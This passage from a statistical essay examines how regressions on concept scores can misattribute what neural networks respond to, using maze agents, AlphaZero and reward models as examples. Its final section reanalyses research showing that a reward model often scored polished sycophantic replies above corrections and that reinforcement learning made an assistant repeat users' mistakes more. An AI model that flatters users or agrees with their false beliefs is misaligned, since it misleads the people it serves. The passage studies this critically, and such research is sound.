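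The straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5×5 region was the most accurate single predictor, but its coefficient was small and had the wrong sign. The very similar distance to the corner square had a large negative coefficient. Both distances had VIFs of about 108, meaning the other five distances accounted for 99% of the variation in each. The coefficients therefore don't show that the network cares about the corner square and not the region around it.

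Mini and colleagues kept the three distances whose regression coefficients had the same sign across 2,000 random splits of the mazes into training and test sets. They also repeated the fit on 200 random subsets of the six variables and report no sign changes for these three, although their original reply to Braun mentioned a few for the distance from the cheese to the corner. A regression on these three alone predicted 82.4% of outcomes, compared with 84.1% for all six.

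A stable sign is some evidence that a variable's effect is real, but the 2,000 fits used heavily overlapping sets of mazes, so they understate how much the coefficients would change with new mazes. A changed sign doesn't prove that a variable is an artefact either, because a distance can have one effect on its own and a different one when other distances are held fixed. The team also relied on their experience of watching and editing mazes when they judged the other three variables uninterpretable.

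### Steps or straight lines?

Two of the three remaining distances were still strongly correlated, at 0.886. Both measure how far the cheese is from the decision square, one in steps along the path and the other in a straight line. Their correlation gives a variance inflation factor (VIF) of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.886²), or about 4.65, close to the 4.64 and 4.66 that the team reported for the three-variable equation. The third distance, from the cheese to the corner, had a VIF of 1.05, so it was only weakly correlated with the other two.

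A mouse that prefers to get its cheese sooner should care about the number of steps to the cheese, since it can't walk through walls. If straight-line distance has a separate effect, the network is also responding to how close the cheese looks. Mini and colleagues draw this conclusion in the main part of their paper, writing that pursuit of the cheese is "perceptually activated". They are more cautious in their appendix, which is justified given the numbers.

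The distance from the cheese to the corner alone predicts 77.3% of outcomes. Adding the number of steps to the cheese raises this to 81.7%, adding the straight-line distance to the cheese instead raises it to 81.9%, and adding both raises it to 82.4%. So distance to the cheese clearly helps to predict the mouse's choice, but using either measure of it works nearly as well as using both. When the team repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 mazes, most of their results held up, but dropping the straight-line distance no longer reduced accuracy.

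The division of credit also shifted for a single network when the regression used fewer mazes. Mini and colleagues first ran the three-variable regression on the 5×5 network with 5,239 mazes, and the coefficients were −0.577 for steps and −0.516 for the straight line. They repeated it on networks trained with regions of other sizes, using about 550 mazes for each, and included the 5×5 network again. This time its coefficients were −0.348 and −0.745. Steps now had the smaller effect, yet both pairs add up to −1.093. The exact match is luck, but collinearity should keep the sum steady while the division varies.

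Across all 13 networks, the coefficients for steps and for the distance from the cheese to the corner were always negative. The coefficient for straight-line distance ranged from −0.745 to 0.150 and was exactly zero for three networks. Some of this variation may be real, since the networks were trained differently. But these figures are weak evidence that maze networks of this kind generally respond to visual closeness.

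Editing mazes by hand gave clearer answers. The team moved walls to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The network became far less likely to head for the cheese, as measured by the probability of its first move towards the cheese rather than by whether it eventually arrived. The network picks its moves partly at random, so a longer path gives it more chances to take a wrong turn, and arrival rates would have fallen even if distance had no effect on the choice.

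Edits that changed the distance from the cheese to the corner also had the predicted effect. In one pair of mazes from Turner and colleagues, the mouse detours four squares to reach cheese near the corner but won't detour two squares for cheese farther from the corner.

The team found it harder to change the straight-line distance without changing something else, and they describe their few results as suggestive and hard to interpret. They were confident that steps and the distance from the cheese to the corner had an effect, but only weakly inclined to believe that straight-line distance did. This ranking seems right, although the edits were informal and the team chose the mazes themselves.

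Experiments inside the network don't settle the question. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, or grids of activations, that seemed to track the cheese's position. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred move at the decision square changed. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The network therefore uses the cheese's position, but both distances depend on that position, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

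### Do the usual remedies help?

Two popular remedies add a penalty for large coefficients to the error that the regression minimises. *Ridge regression* penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. Splitting a coefficient of 1 equally between two concepts halves this penalty, since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so ridge tends to pull the coefficients of correlated concepts towards each other, as *Regression shrinkage and grouping of highly correlated predictors with HORSES* (2013) notes. For the network that responds only to A, adding a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squares to the average squared error gives A a coefficient of 0.73 and B one of 0.23. With a penalty ten times as large, the coefficients are 0.37 and 0.28. These estimates are much steadier from sample to sample than the least-squares ones, but B's is wrong every time, since its coefficient should be 0.

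Ridge is especially misleading when correlated concepts have opposite effects, which *Random lasso* (2011) says is not rare in practice. For example, a reward model might favour detail and penalise repetition, though both increase with length. Ridge would pull the two coefficients toward each other and could hide their opposite effects.

The *lasso* penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is the same for 0.5 and 0.5 as for 1 and 0. It can set coefficients to exactly zero, and it tends to keep one variable from a strongly correlated group and drop the rest. *Dual Lasso Selector* (2017) describes the choice as random and warns that the lasso may drop the others even when all the variables in the group matter. *Random lasso* adds that the lasso would keep different variables in different samples from the same source. In the example with A and B, the lasso would probably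 keep A, which is correct, but it might also drop a concept that the network does use. Mini and colleagues used a lasso penalty in all their maze regressions, so the three zeros for straight-line distance don't show that those networks ignored it.

Both penalties can improve predictions. But when the data don't show which of the correlated concepts a network values, each penalty divides the credit by its own rule. Ridge tends to share it among them, and the lasso tends to concentrate it on fewer. Vanhove's *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing* makes a similar criticism of the common remedies for collinearity, arguing that they bias the estimates, change the question, or do both.

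Without B in the regression, A's coefficient no longer estimates A's effect with B held fixed. In the example this does no harm, because B is irrelevant. But a researcher who dropped A instead would find a coefficient of 0.9 on B, an R² of 0.81 and a VIF of 1, and would see no sign of a mistake.

Merging correlated concepts into one score also changes the question, but sometimes the new question is better. O'Brien gives the example of predicting students' grades from two achievement tests. If both tests measure the same thing, each coefficient in a regression on both measures how achievement relates to grades with achievement held fixed, which makes little sense. Averaging the tests solves the problem and probably measures achievement more reliably. The sycophancy regression of human preferences also combined some overlapping features. In the maze, merging the two distances into "closeness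 to the cheese" would give a stable coefficient, but it would no longer show whether visual closeness matters.

Merging correlated features doesn't always solve the problem. Bondade (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable and Reliable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease*, used the typing rhythms of 85 people to infer how much each seemed to value speed, among other things. Two of the original four features correlated at 1.000, so any division of weight between them fitted equally well, and 17.6% of people had a weight on speed with an unexpected sign. Bondade merged the two features and reports that this fixed the signs, but according to the paper, only 77% of people had the expected sign afterwards, fewer than before. The merged feature still correlated with speed at 0.946.

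In resampling, the researcher repeats the fit on many random samples of the inputs and looks at how much the coefficients vary. This doesn't change the original estimates, but it is a good way to discover that a division of credit between concepts is unreliable, and it would reveal the instability in the example with 100 inputs. It can't detect the kind of error that Winship and Western describe, because a flaw in the equation shifts the coefficients in roughly the same direction in every sample.

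The most direct remedy is to collect inputs on which one concept is high and the other is low. In the example with 100 inputs, adding 25 more of the same kind would reduce the standard error of B's coefficient only from 0.23 to 0.21. Adding 25 on which one concept was a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below would reduce it to 0.10, which would otherwise take about 380 more ordinary inputs. People who study networks can often create the inputs they need by writing a prompt or building a maze, whereas sociologists and doctors usually have to accept the correlations they find.

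Researchers can't always vary one correlated concept without changing the other. In chess, an extra queen rarely comes without extra mobility, and the maze team struggled to change the straight-line distance alone. Inputs that break a familiar correlation are also unusual by definition, and a network may process them differently from the inputs it normally receives. A coefficient estimated mostly from unusual inputs could be precise and still describe ordinary ones badly, so it is worth checking whether the equation fits both kinds about equally well.

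## What happens when a concept that matters is left out?

If the output depends on a concept that isn't on the list, the regression attributes part of that concept's effect to the listed concepts correlated with it. Statisticians call this error *omitted-variable bias*. It differs from collinearity, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the listed concepts.

### How the bias arises

Suppose a reward model's score depends on the length and accuracy of a response (leaving out intercepts for simplicity):

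reward = −0.3 × length + 1.0 × accuracy + remainder

Among equally accurate responses, longer ones get lower scores. But suppose longer responses also tend to be more accurate, with accuracy rising by 0.6 on average for each unit of length:

accuracy = 0.6 × length + rest of accuracy

The rest of accuracy is the part that is uncorrelated with length. A researcher who scores the responses only for length is in effect fitting the equation that results from substituting the second line into the first:

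reward = (−0.3 + 1.0 × 0.6) × length + (rest of accuracy + remainder)

Length therefore gets a coefficient of +0.3, and the reward model appears to favour the property it penalises. In general:

estimated coefficient = true coefficient + (effect of the omitted concept × slope of the omitted concept on the included one)

The "true coefficient" here is the one the regression would give if it included the omitted concept. If the list has other concepts, the slope is measured with them held fixed. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, derive the same formula and point out that it holds whether or not the full equation describes causes.

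The bias is zero if either factor in the brackets is zero. For example, if a reward model depended heavily on politeness, but politeness was uncorrelated with length, leaving politeness out would lower R² without biasing the coefficient on length. A low R² therefore doesn't prove that the coefficients are biased.

The coefficient of +0.3 correctly describes the sample, where longer responses get higher rewards on average. But padding a response without making it more accurate would lower its reward by 0.3 per unit.

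Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error caused by leaving out a concept. Suppose length and accuracy each have a variance of 1, and the remainder in the full equation has a variance of 0.36. With 100 responses, the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient on length runs from about 0.10 to 0.50. With 10,000, it runs from 0.28 to 0.32, still centered on the same wrong value.

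### Why not include every concept?

Scoring the inputs for every concept anyone can think of helps if the missing concept is among them, but much of the bias can remain if the added concepts are only imperfect stand-ins for it.

Press (2025), in *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research*, demonstrated this with a deliberately implausible hypothesis, that drinking alcohol directly leads people to inhale things like spray paint to get high. Using a US survey of 56,705 people and controlling for 13 factors, including age, income, education and health, Press found that one more day of drinking per week was associated with a 9% to 23% higher chance of having tried each of 11 inhalants. All 11 results were statistically significant. When Press also controlled for marijuana, seven hallucinogens and cigarettes, the associations were smaller, but three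 were still significant. Press suspects that traits such as thrill-seeking, which the survey questions capture only partly, explain the pattern.

Press then simulated a survey in which one hidden trait influences every answer but the answers don't influence each other. The false coefficient shrank only in proportion to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of predictors. If the answers correlate at 0.15, Press's formulas give a false coefficient of about 0.05 even with eight controls. With 50,000 people the standard error is about 0.018, so the false coefficient would still be statistically significant. Concept scores for text may well follow this pattern, since the general quality of a response probably affects its scores for accuracy, detail and clarity.

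Adding concepts can also change what the other coefficients mean. In the example, adding accuracy changes the coefficient on length from +0.3 to −0.3. Which number better describes the effect of lengthening a response depends on why longer responses are more accurate, which can't be determined from these data. If a writer adds length by including more correct information, each extra unit of length brings 0.6 units of accuracy, and the reward rises by 0.3. The −0.3 leaves out this benefit because it compares responses of equal accuracy. If length and accuracy go together only because careful writers produce longer and more accurate responses, lengthening a given response doesn't make it more accurate, and −0.3 is the better guide.

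*The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes how often researchers overlook this distinction. Medical papers commonly print all the coefficients from a regression in their second table, which can lead readers to interpret them all in the same way. In the paper's example, a regression predicts strokes from HIV infection, smoking and age. The example assumes that age affects smoking, that both affect the risk of HIV infection, and that all three affect the risk of stroke. The coefficient on HIV then estimates the whole effect of HIV on the risk of stroke. The coefficient on smoking leaves out any effect that smoking has by raising the risk of HIV infection, and the coefficient on age leaves out any effect that age has through smoking or HIV.

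An omitted variable can distort some coefficients and not others. In Westreich and Greenland's example, a regression of stroke on HIV, smoking and age, an unmeasured factor that affects both smoking and stroke makes the coefficients on smoking and age wrong but leaves the one on HIV right. Epidemiologists often care about only one coefficient and include the other variables as controls. Researchers who run a concept regression usually want to interpret all the coefficients, so the problem is more serious for them.

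The coefficient on age is wrong in that example because the regression controls for smoking, which depends on both age and the unmeasured factor. Controlling for such a variable can make a concept appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a reward model's output equals the accuracy of a response, and politeness is unrelated to accuracy. A regression on politeness alone would correctly give it a coefficient of zero. Now the researcher adds an overall quality rating, which equals accuracy plus politeness. The reward then equals the rating minus politeness, so the regression gives politeness a coefficient of −1, with an R² of 1. Among responses with the same rating, the more polite ones are less accurate, so they get lower rewards.

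Westreich and Greenland suggest using different regressions for different effects. To estimate the whole effect of smoking, for instance, one would leave out HIV. Choosing what to leave out requires a view about which concepts affect which, and that view can't come from the regression itself. For text, it also requires deciding which kind of change to consider, such as adding information or adding padding.

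### Looking for the missing concept in the errors

If the output depends on an omitted concept, the inputs with the largest errors may have that concept in common. In the example, responses that are unusually accurate for their length get higher rewards than the regression predicts. Someone who read the responses with the largest errors might notice that they are accurate and add accuracy to the list of concepts.

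McGrath and colleagues found a pattern of this kind with a probe rather than a concept regression. They trained the probe to predict Stockfish 8's overall score for a position from the activations at AlphaZero's tenth layer, and examined the worst 0.05% of its errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often without losing anything in return.

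McGrath and colleagues attribute this to how the two programs search. Stockfish searches further ahead when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring formula doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be lost. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. The probe's predictions apparently reflected that threat, while Stockfish's score did not.

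Twelve out of twelve is unlikely to be chance, since strong players rarely leave a queen where the opponent can take it, except during an exchange. McGrath and colleagues report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried, and that they didn't adjust the cutoff for extreme errors. They expect such clear cases to be rare, because many errors come from a poor fit. The discovery also depended on people recognising what the positions had in common, which is much easier for a threatened queen than for a subtle positional advantage.

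Eshuijs and colleagues used a concept regression's errors to find features to add to it. They looked for responses whose rewards differed most from what their harm scores predicted, and turned the patterns they noticed into text features, including cautionary phrases, refusals, referrals to a professional, and questions to the user. They then refitted the regression with the harm score and nine features, using 15,636 responses to users who wanted encouragement.

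| Setting | R² with harm score alone | R² with text features added |
|---|---|---|
| Political conversations | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Advice on trying something harmful | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Therapy conversations | 0.05 | 0.24 |

In the therapy setting, phrases of caution had a larger standardised coefficient than harm. Responses that asked the user questions tended to get higher rewards. A response could therefore please the simulated user without encouraging the harmful habit, and a regression on harm alone would have missed this. Eshuijs and colleagues chose the features after looking at some of the responses. This tends to inflate R², but probably only slightly with nine features and about 5,000 responses per setting.

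The new coefficients still need careful interpretation. Phrases of caution presumably help make a response less encouraging, so the coefficient on harm in the larger regression leaves out some of the effect of discouraging the user. About three quarters of the variation in the therapy rewards is also still unexplained, which could be due to more missing concepts, nonlinear effects, or inconsistent ratings by the judge.

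The omitted concepts that cause the most bias also tend to be the hardest to detect from the errors. Least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with every listed concept, so the errors contain only the part of an omitted concept that the listed ones can't predict. When accuracy correlates with length at 0.6, the errors contain 64% of the variation in accuracy. At a correlation of 0.95, they would contain only about 10%, while the bias in the coefficient on length would grow from 0.6 to 0.95.

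### Concepts without names

Researchers can't list a concept that nobody has thought of. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, so it may well use such concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for them and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

Schut and colleagues first compared AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games with its activations on 17,184 positions from human games. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. They treat this count as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts, and take the difference as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't.

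To find individual concepts, they took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in strength, chose different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction in the activations that separated the selected line from the rejected ones at every step, using as few activations as possible. Each such direction is a candidate concept, and it gives any position a score even if nobody can describe what it measures.

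Most of the candidates failed one of two tests:

- **Teachability.** Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in other positions with the same concept. They compared this with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of candidates.
- **Novelty.** They checked whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept better than activations from human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

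Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

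| Grandmaster (anonymised) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but two of them by only one or two puzzles, and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The later puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The scoring may also have understated what the grandmasters learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. One grandmaster found the right move for a concept before the lesson, but afterwards missed the right move in a new position that used the same concept.

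It is also unclear how new the concepts are. A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, argues that the grandmasters may have already known the ideas and missed the moves because they couldn't calculate as far as AlphaZero. One of the study's examples fits this explanation. AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, a familiar idea, but the move's full value depended on a queen sacrifice several moves later. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is slightly more cautious, saying the results "suggest" an improvement where the preprint says "show".

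The discovered concepts are probably correlated with those on the usual lists, which matters more for concept regression than whether grandmasters can learn the new concepts. Schut and colleagues linked the discovered concepts to familiar ones, and one had its strongest links with space and the recapture of pieces. If AlphaZero's evaluation depends on that concept, a regression that includes space but omits the concept would attribute some of its effect to space. The study didn't measure how large this error would be. McGrath and colleagues' value regression used positions from human games, where concepts specific to AlphaZero's play may rarely matter, so a good fit would not show that the list was complete.

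### How strong would the missing concept have to be?

Researchers can't measure a concept they haven't identified, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to change a conclusion. This is called *sensitivity analysis* (a different use of the word from a network's sensitivity to a concept). Cinelli and Hazlett describe the strength of an omitted variable by two shares:

- the share of the variation in the included concept that it accounts for, after allowing for the other listed concepts
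- the share of the variation in the output that it accounts for, out of what the regression leaves unexplained

Their *robustness value*, or RV, is the level that both shares would have to reach to bring the coefficient to zero. If both are lower, the omitted variable can't explain the result away. The formula needs only the coefficient's *t*-value, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom, which are the number of inputs minus the number of fitted coefficients:

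RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f² = t² ÷ degrees of freedom

For the coefficient of +0.3 on length, f² is about 0.09 and the RV is about 0.26. An omitted concept that accounted for 26% of the variation in length and 26% of the unexplained variation in reward could reduce the coefficient to zero. Accuracy accounts for 36% of the first and 64% of the second, which is enough to reverse the coefficient's sign. A researcher who had never scored accuracy could still calculate the RV and ask whether any plausible concept was that strong.

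Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend considering the extreme case where the omitted concept accounts for all of the unexplained variation in the output. It would then need to account for only 8% of the variation in length, or a correlation of about 0.29. This is a useful warning for regressions with a low R², which leave a lot of variation for an omitted concept to explain.

A larger sample shrinks the standard error but does not raise the robustness value (RV). In the example, the RV is about 0.26 with either 100 responses or 10,000. With 100,000 inputs, a coefficient ten times its standard error would look very secure, but its RV would be only about 0.03. *Long Story Short* (2021) reports RVs of about 0.01 and 0.02 for an estimate of how demand responds to price, and concludes that imperfectly measured income could plausibly overturn the result.

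It is harder to judge how strong an omitted variable could plausibly be. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest using a listed variable as a benchmark. Their example is a study of whether people injured in attacks on villages in Darfur became more favourable to peace. The attackers knew little about individuals but did target women, so arguably no omitted factor is likely to be as strongly related to injury as gender is. Cinelli and Hazlett then calculate how much bias a factor as strong as gender could cause. They warn against comparing an omitted variable with the ordinary coefficients of the listed ones, because the omission may have distorted those too.

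This kind of argument is weaker for neural networks. In Darfur, it relied on knowledge of how the attacks happened, and researchers rarely know as much about what a network responds to. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that there is no inherent reason to assume that the bias from observed variables indicates the size of the bias from unobserved ones. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) finds that even when a different measure of robustness is large, a much weaker omitted variable can reverse the coefficient's sign. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods can mislead when the omitted variable is correlated with the listed controls, as omitted concepts in chess or text usually will be.

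A low robustness value is therefore easier to interpret than a high one. If a weak omitted concept could reverse a coefficient, the regression is poor evidence of what the network responds to. If only a strong one could reverse it, the conclusion is safer but still depends on a judgment that no such concept exists. Researchers can sometimes avoid that judgment by rewriting a response to change only its length and scoring it again.

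## Do the concept scores measure what their names say?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that each score measures the concept it is named after. That is safe for length and the number of queens on a chessboard, which a program can count. It is less safe for truthfulness, politeness or sycophancy, which a person or a language model has to judge. If a score labelled "sycophancy" mostly measures warmth, readers will draw the wrong conclusion from its coefficient, however precisely the regression estimates it.

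### Checking a score without knowing the right answers

Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests, since nobody can directly observe how anxious a person is. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. It would help if the scores also correlated with an established anxiety scale and with friends' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Construct validity rests on accumulated evidence like this, because no single criterion defines the property.

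Cronbach and Meehl warn that the criterion used to check a test may be no better than the test. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A drawing test for rigidity that disagreed with this rating would not necessarily be wrong. Human judgment, the obvious criterion for sycophancy, may be flawed in the same way, since a crowdworker may call a reply sycophantic because of its exclamation marks.

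Suppose a language model rates responses for sycophancy from 1 to 10. If it gives nearly the same ratings when asked again, the ratings have high *reliability*. If they also agree with a very different measurement, such as whether the assistant changes its answer when the user states the opposite opinion, they have *convergent validity*. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats these as two ends of a scale, since reliability is agreement between similar methods and convergent validity is agreement between different ones. The paper also requires *discriminant validity*. Here, that means the ratings should not simply follow some other property, such as warmth, so a friendly reply that corrects the user's mistake should get a low score for sycophancy.

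To test for this, Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two properties by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. With invented numbers, part of the result might look like this:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's sycophancy rating, asked twice | 0.90 |
| Model's sycophancy rating and people's sycophancy rating | 0.45 |
| Model's sycophancy rating and model's warmth rating | 0.70 |
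| Model's sycophancy rating and people's warmth rating | 0.43 |

Although the values in the first two rows look reasonable, there is little evidence that the model's sycophancy rating measures sycophancy in particular, because it follows people's warmth ratings almost as well as their sycophancy ratings. The value in the third row is high partly because both ratings come from the same model, which may give the responses it prefers favorable ratings on every concept.

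Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's character by peer ratings and by a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The word-association test was unreliable, which lowers its correlations, but correcting for unreliability in both measures raises the 0.13 only to about 0.27. Classmates seem to have rated each child largely on a general impression. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, and it is a risk whenever one labeller scores responses for twenty concepts.

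A test of "social intelligence" from the same period lacked discriminant validity. Three of its subtests correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, but with differently designed subtests of ordinary mental ability at 0.29 to 0.40. The three subtests apparently did not share a separate social ability.

Scores can also agree for a reason unrelated to their name. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined statistical models that extract a few underlying "capabilities" from language models' results on many tests. Larger models do better on most tests, and when the analysis ignored size, the extracted capabilities largely tracked the number of parameters.

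Samuel Messick, a theorist of testing, distinguished two ways a score can fail to measure a property. It may leave out part of the property (*under-representation*) or respond to something else (*irrelevant variance*). *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) applies this distinction to language models that label text. A sycophancy score based only on open praise is an example of under-representation, because it misses replies that silently ignore a user's error. If the score rises with a reply's warmth, it has irrelevant variance. Messick also wanted evidence about the process that produces a score, which a high correlation doesn't provide.

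Researchers who test language models often skip these checks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 standard tests, or benchmarks. Most of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned a property whose meaning is disputed, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and some of these only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

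### Random error gives credit to the wrong concept

A score can measure the right property and still contain random error. With a single concept, this error only pulls the coefficient towards zero. With several correlated concepts, it also makes the regression attribute some of one concept's effect to another.

Suppose a reward model's output equals T, the truthfulness of a response. N, the degree to which the response agrees with the user, has no effect. Users are often right, so T and N correlate at 0.7. Both have a variance of 1, and the researcher scores N perfectly but T with a reliability of 0.6, which means that 60% of the variation in the T scores comes from truthfulness and 40% is noise. A regression of the output on the two scores then gives

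output = 0.43 × score for T + 0.40 × N + remainder

The network appears to value agreement almost as much as truthfulness. (If the researcher standardises the scores, T's coefficient is 0.56 and N's is still 0.40.) The regression gives N a coefficient because the noisy score leaves out some information about T, and N supplies part of it. With *r* for the reliability of T's score and ρ for the correlation between T and N, the coefficients are:

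coefficient on T = *r*(1 − ρ²) ÷ (1 − *r*ρ²)

coefficient on N = ρ(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*ρ²)

| Reliability of T's score | Coefficient on T | Coefficient on N |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Below a reliability of about 0.58, the irrelevant concept gets the larger coefficient.

The usual checks don't reveal the mistake. Adding N raises R² from 0.60 to 0.71, and would do so on new inputs too, because N does help predict the output. The variance inflation factor is only 1.4. More data doesn't help, because this is a version of the omitted-concept problem. With only 100 inputs, the false coefficient is already about six standard errors from zero. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) showed that the rate of false positives could approach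 100% with large samples and moderately reliable measures.

Scoring each response several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise. If the errors are independent, averaging four scores with a reliability of 0.6 raises the reliability to 0.86 and lowers N's coefficient to 0.17. Researchers can also correct the regression for a known reliability, which in this example would recover the coefficients of 1 and 0 exactly. But the correction requires an accurate reliability estimate, and a language model that makes the same mistake every time will look more reliable than it is. If the researcher assumed a reliability of 0.8 when the true figure was 0.6, N would still get a coefficient of 0.28.

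A more elaborate approach uses several indicators of each property to estimate how the underlying properties correlate. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* extends Campbell and Fiske's framework this way, partly because earlier statistical versions of the framework often failed to produce a solution. These methods can allow for random error in each indicator, but not for an error that all the indicators share.

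### What the sycophancy regression measured

The regression of human preferences in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* depended heavily on its labels. Anthropic researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on the 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or better written, and could answer that the two were similar. The researchers coded its answers as 1, −1 or 0. The fit started from the assumption that every coefficient was probably near zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

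The regression predicts 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, which is good evidence that the labels together contain much of the information that matters to people's choices. This accuracy is little evidence about whether each label measures the concept it is named after, because swapping the names "truthful" and "well written" would leave the accuracy unchanged.

Each feature had a modest effect, changing a response's chance of winning against an otherwise equal one by at most about 6 percentage points, from 50% to roughly 56%. Two of GPT-4's questions were about agreement, one with views the user had stated and the other with views the user had implied. Their estimated coefficients had the strongest negative correlation of any pair, about −0.3. This is a sign of collinearity, so the researchers reported the two effects combined.

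To check how stable the results were, they also repeated the fit six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time. They then repeated it with individual features removed, to imitate omitting a concept. Agreement with the user was always among the most predictive features, though authoritativeness was sometimes more predictive. Truthfulness was also rewarded.

These checks deal with sampling and omitted features, but not with problems in the labels. The paper defines sycophancy as seeking approval "in unwanted ways", but GPT-4 was asked which response better matched the user's preferences, biases and beliefs. A reply can do that by flattering the user, confirming something true, or respecting a request for a short answer. The label therefore measures agreement, and a crowdworker who prefers agreement is rewarding sycophancy only if the agreement was unwarranted.

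Random error in the labels may also have inflated the apparent effect of agreement. Truthfulness is hard to judge, and it presumably correlates with agreement because users are often right. If GPT-4 scored truthfulness with more error than agreement, the regression would have attributed some of truthfulness's effect to agreement, as in the example with T and N. The researchers acknowledge that the labels may contain errors but consider this unimportant because the dataset is large. A large dataset averages out random error in the outcome, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by random error in the predictors. The researchers inspected labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2, an Anthropic model, as the labeller, which makes gross mistakes seem less likely. But they give no error rate for truthfulness or agreement, so the size of the bias is unknown.

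The regression also describes the choices of crowdworkers, and a reward model trained on those choices may learn something different. The researchers therefore separately tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. That reward model was trained on some of these choices, along with other human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness.

In one test, the reward model scored different replies to a user who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison was lopsided because the bare correction explained nothing. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, although for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Even this comparison somewhat favoured sycophancy, because the researchers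 had used another reward model to pick the best of 4,096 sycophantic replies, so it is best read as a test of whether a very polished falsehood can outscore a decent correction.

Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were judging somebody else's mistake and couldn't look anything up, so their errors probably came more from being persuaded than from wanting to hear their own views.

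Using the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When it selected the best of up to 32 replies, the assistant deferred less to users' wrong answers and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant repeated more of users' mistakes and tailored its feedback more to what they liked. With a request for truthfulness added to the start of each conversation, the reward model consistently selected less sycophantic replies than it did without one.

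The misconception test is stronger evidence about sycophancy than the regression, because the researchers knew that the user's claim was false, so any reply that agreed with it was wrong to do so. There may be a few exceptions, since the researchers drew up part of the list with GPT-4 and checked it themselves.

### Was the agreement warranted?

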